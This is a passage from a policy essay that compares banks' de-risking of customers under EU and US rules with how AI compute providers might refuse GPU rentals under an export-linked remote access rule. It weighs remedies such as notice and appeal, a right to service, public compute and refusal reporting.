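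Compute providers mostly don't have this problem, because the remote access rule depends on headquarters and the number of chips rather than on secret reports about suspicious tenants. An operator can tell the Malaysian startup that it could not establish who controls the founders' shares, or that 64 chips would take the data centre over the threshold. The startup can then send better documents or ask for 58 chips. If a government adopted Egan and Heim's scheme, it might want secrecy about the customers that providers report, but those customers would be far larger than the startup.

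A precise reason for refusal can also help a front company by showing it which documents to improve. A provider can reduce this risk by telling the customer which fact it could not confirm, but not how it spotted a forgery.

#### Notice and appeal for compute

Ninety days' notice would be too long for a large tenant. The developer with a hidden Chinese owner and 3,200 H200s could finish its training run in that time. Thirty H200s could perform at most about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, around 1 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4. A compute rule could therefore give long notice to small tenants and much shorter notice to large ones, with an exception where the law requires the provider to stop service immediately.

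Applicants need a deadline for the provider's decision more than they need a notice period. Many firms in the shell-company experiment turned risky customers away by not replying, so a rule should treat silence as a refusal after, say, ten working days. The applicant could then ask for a review by someone who did not make the first decision.

A foreign researcher would probably gain most from this protection, because providers often get a simple fact wrong in these cases, such as where the person lives. Within days of the complaints, Slack restored most of the accounts it had closed in error. A startup that already had chips would benefit from notice, since it could copy its data and look for another provider. An applicant that is too expensive to check would get a clearer letter but would still be refused chips. A provider whose data centre is full can also tell every applicant that it has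 no capacity, and a startup cannot disprove this without seeing the waiting list.

### A right to service

Directive 2014/92/EU gives any consumer who legally lives in the EU the right to a basic payment account for deposits, withdrawals, transfers, direct debits and card payments. Banks may not discriminate against these consumers because of their nationality. Some countries, such as Croatia and Luxembourg, require only their larger banks to offer the accounts.

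Banks opened nearly two million basic accounts in 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *EC publishes second report on assembling payment account data under PAD* (2025). But the right to a basic account applies only as far as a bank can also meet its anti-money-laundering duties, and the Payment Accounts Directive (PAD) does not explain how to reconcile the two.

#### Refusals despite the right

In its 2022 opinion, the EBA reported that de-risking occurred in the great majority of member states and that national regulators often considered it unwarranted. The EBA counts refusals of individual customers as de-risking, as well as the dropping of whole categories. The banks that responded said they did not drop whole categories, but the EBA concluded from regulators and other sources that this was not always true. It also received 293 responses to a public call for evidence, mostly from people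 and firms who said they had lost service. The EBA could not always tell whether money-laundering risk or something else, such as credit risk, was the reason.

The EBA's *Guidelines on policies and controls for the effective management of money laundering* (2023) tell banks to ensure their procedures do not lead to blanket refusals. Before rejecting a customer, a bank should consider every milder measure that could reasonably work, such as closer monitoring or limits on transfers. It should record each refusal and the reason, and show the record to its regulator on request. Banks should also decide in advance which other documents they will accept from asylum seekers without passports. Banks must "make every effort to comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines carry no fines of their own.

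Banks have continued to refuse customers. Vixio's *Difficulties Persist For Expat Payment Accounts In The EU* reports that opening an account is disproportionately hard for asylum seekers, refugees and citizens of other member states, often because they lack standard identity documents. In a survey of activists in exile by ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, 27 per cent reported difficulty opening personal accounts and 52 per cent reported difficulty opening accounts for their organisations. The right to an account could explain this gap, since it covers individuals but not organisations, but the gap could equally arise because organisations are harder to check.

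#### The Jenec judgment

In June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on how far the right to a basic account extends. A Slovenian bank had refused a man an account in 2022 because he was on a US sanctions list. No court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and neither the United Nations, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026) summarises the judgment as holding that the US listing is relevant, but that the bank may refuse him only if it assesses him individually and finds that it cannot manage the risk with measures proportionate to the bank's nature and size.

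This is a clear legal ban on de-risking, but it has limits. The man applied in 2022, and four years later the Slovenian court still had to apply the ruling to his case. The exception for banks that cannot manage the risk may also be broad. The law firm Elias Neocleous & Co's *Jenec* lists a bank's dependence on foreign correspondents and dollar payments among the factors the bank may weigh. So a small bank might lawfully refuse a customer because it fears losing its correspondent bank, provided it has examined the customer first.

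#### A basic right to chips

A similar right for compute could require large clouds to rent up to eight chips, at their listed price, to any resident customer they can legally serve. The provider would still be paid about $105,000 for eight H200s over six months. But a provider whose data centre is full would have to take the eight chips from another customer.

The cloud could reserve 200 of its 10,000 H200s for this purpose, enough to serve 25 startups with eight chips each. If half of the reserve stood idle on average, the cloud would lose about $2.4 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of its revenue. A hyperscaler could afford this more easily than a reseller with forty customers.

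A right limited to individuals, like the EU's, would help the Iranian student in Germany get only eight of the thirty chips and would do nothing for startups. An American version that also covered companies would let the two-person American startup get all the chips it wants. The Malaysian startup would still gain little, because it wants 64 chips and is not resident in Europe or the United States.

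A right to service cannot help customers whom the law itself excludes. A large Chinese company that needs 5,000 chips but cannot get a licence would still go without, as would a student living in Tehran whom the provider cannot serve because of sanctions. Rights in one country may also conflict with rules in another. A European court could order a data centre to serve someone on a US list, but it could not make the United States keep supplying that data centre with chips.

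### Bans on refusing whole classes

President Trump's fair banking order of August 2025 tries to stop banks from refusing customers for politicised or unlawful reasons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it directs bank regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals, because the concept can lead banks to refuse customers for political reasons. Regulators must also look for past cases of politicised or unlawful debanking and can punish the banks responsible.

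Alvarez & Marsal (2026) report that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) removed reputation risk from its guidance in September 2025. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that large banks had used reputational or values-based criteria in their policies, and signalled that it would hold them to account. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, planned rules to stop its examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. Alvarez & Marsal also warn banks that the common policy of closing an account after three suspicious activity reports may no longer satisfy regulators.

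These steps address pressure from regulators and political motives more than the cost of checks, so they would not help a remittance shop whose bank drops it to save $5,000. The order also does not list nationality among its forbidden grounds, so a similar order for cloud companies would protect a startup whose founders had unpopular politics but not an Iranian student. A rule modeled on the EU's ban on nationality discrimination in basic accounts would protect the student better.

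The OCC had tried a broader approach in the final weeks of Trump's first term, with a "fair access" rule that required the largest banks to assess customers individually against measurable standards. The Biden administration put the rule on hold, as Covington notes, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

#### Who carries the risk

The main objection to such bans is that they force firms to carry risks they would rather avoid. If a ban made the bank accept all 1,000 trading companies that look alike on paper, it would expect to lose an average of $9,000 on each, or $9 million in total, and it would let in the 50 fronts. The bank might recover the money from other customers or leave the business.

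A ban on class-based refusal would still let a firm refuse a customer after an individual assessment, but that assessment costs money. A full data centre would have to spend $20,000 investigating the Malaysian startup, which is worth only $4,150 to it. Without a safe harbour, the operator would also still face the expected penalty for a customer it had tried to avoid.

Applicants could pay for their own checks. For the Malaysian startup, $20,000 is about 1.2 per cent of a year's rent for 64 chips, so it would probably pay. For the student, a $15,000 legal opinion would double the cost of renting thirty chips for a week. A ban combined with applicant-paid checks would therefore suit a growing startup much better than a student or a company with little money.

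A ban would also have to cover chip suppliers. If the law forbade a neocloud to refuse all Chinese tenants, but its supplier would sell it chips only if it refused them, the neocloud would have to break the law or go without the chips. The law could make the supplier's condition unenforceable for small, lawful tenants. This would be only a partial remedy, because the supplier might then find another excuse to sell its scarce chips elsewhere.

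### Publicly backed channels

Governments can also help create a channel for customers whom firms would rather avoid. After Barclays gave notice to about 250 money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the British government worked with the World Bank on a "safer corridor" for remittances to Somalia. They wanted to strengthen checks at each stage of a transfer, from sender to recipient, so that banks could trust the whole route.

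In the formula, a safer corridor lowers *p* for every bank that uses it. But progress was slow, and the scheme seems to have done little to bring large banks back. One likely reason is that it could not protect them from penalties, especially American ones. Somalia also had weak financial supervision, which an agreement made in London could not quickly fix.

A corridor for compute would be easier to build for researchers than for startups, because universities don't know who owns a startup. A group of universities could check each applicant's identity, residence and project, and one or two providers could reserve chips for those who pass. The Iranian student in Germany would be a natural user. The US government would need to confirm in writing that serving these researchers was lawful, as it did in effect when it licensed GitHub to serve users in Iran.

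#### Public compute and who may use it

Public computing programmes avoid commercial providers' profit calculation altogether. The three best-known examples differ in how far they have got and whom they serve:

| Programme | What it offers | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Computing time from agencies and companies, through a pilot that began in January 2024 | Mainly researchers and educators at US institutions; some small firms with federal grants |
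| CalCompute | A planned public cloud in California | Not yet settled |
| European AI factories | Time on public supercomputers, with technical support | Mainly researchers and companies based in the EU or associated countries |

Eligibility for the American and European programmes depends mostly on where a user lives or works, or where a company is established, rather than on nationality. An Iranian student at an American university could apply to the American pilot through the university, subject to sanctions and export rules. The student in Germany could not, but could apply for time on a European machine. A startup in Berlin could apply to an AI factory, while the Malaysian startup would first have to establish itself in Europe. The two-person American startup would probably not qualify for the American pilot unless it had a federal grant.

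CalCompute is not yet available to customers who are refused elsewhere. A California law of September 2025 created a group to plan it, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the project depends on further funding.

Premise 4 is that refused customers lack equally good alternatives. Public compute weakens it more for researchers than for startups, because a researcher can often wait for a committee to allocate time, while a startup with paying users needs chips around the clock. Commercial providers may also turn away awkward customers more readily if they can tell them to apply to a public programme.

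### Counting refusals

Without data on refusals, nobody can tell how much over-compliance a rule causes. The EU requires member states to report how many basic accounts banks open and what share of applications they refuse. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission issues second report based on Article 27 PAD* (2025), refusal rates varied greatly between countries, but some governments had not supplied all the figures, so it is hard to know whether banks in one country are stricter or just count refusals differently.

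EU banks must also notify regulators when they refuse accounts to payment companies. The EBA found that some companies reported refusals that never appeared in these notifications. Regulators had no standard form for the notifications, and banks did not have to report closures of existing accounts. The EBA concluded that nobody could quantify the scale of de-risking.

A compute rule could avoid some of these mistakes by having every large provider fill in the same form. The provider would report how many applications it accepted, refused or left unanswered, grouped by the number of chips and the country of the customer's headquarters. It would also record the main reason, such as a legal prohibition, unclear ownership, the cost of checks or a lack of capacity. For individual applicants, country of residence and nationality should be separate entries where the provider already has them. Otherwise,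 the Iranian student would be counted only as a German resident. Regulators could publish totals without naming customers.

Even accurate refusal figures can overstate or understate how many customers are shut out. Suppose 20 startups each apply to five providers, and the first four refuse them while the fifth accepts. The providers would report 80 refusals in 100 applications, although every startup got access to chips. Conversely, startups that expect a refusal may never apply, which would make the refusal rate misleadingly low. Regulators could supplement the reports with a survey of startups and with test applications that differ only in the applicant's country.

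Reporting could show whether a provider that claims to have no capacity for small Malaysian customers still finds chips for similar American ones, though it would not directly get chips for a startup or a researcher. Ideally, providers would have started counting refusals before 19 November 2026, because without earlier figures it will be hard to tell how many the remote access rule has caused.
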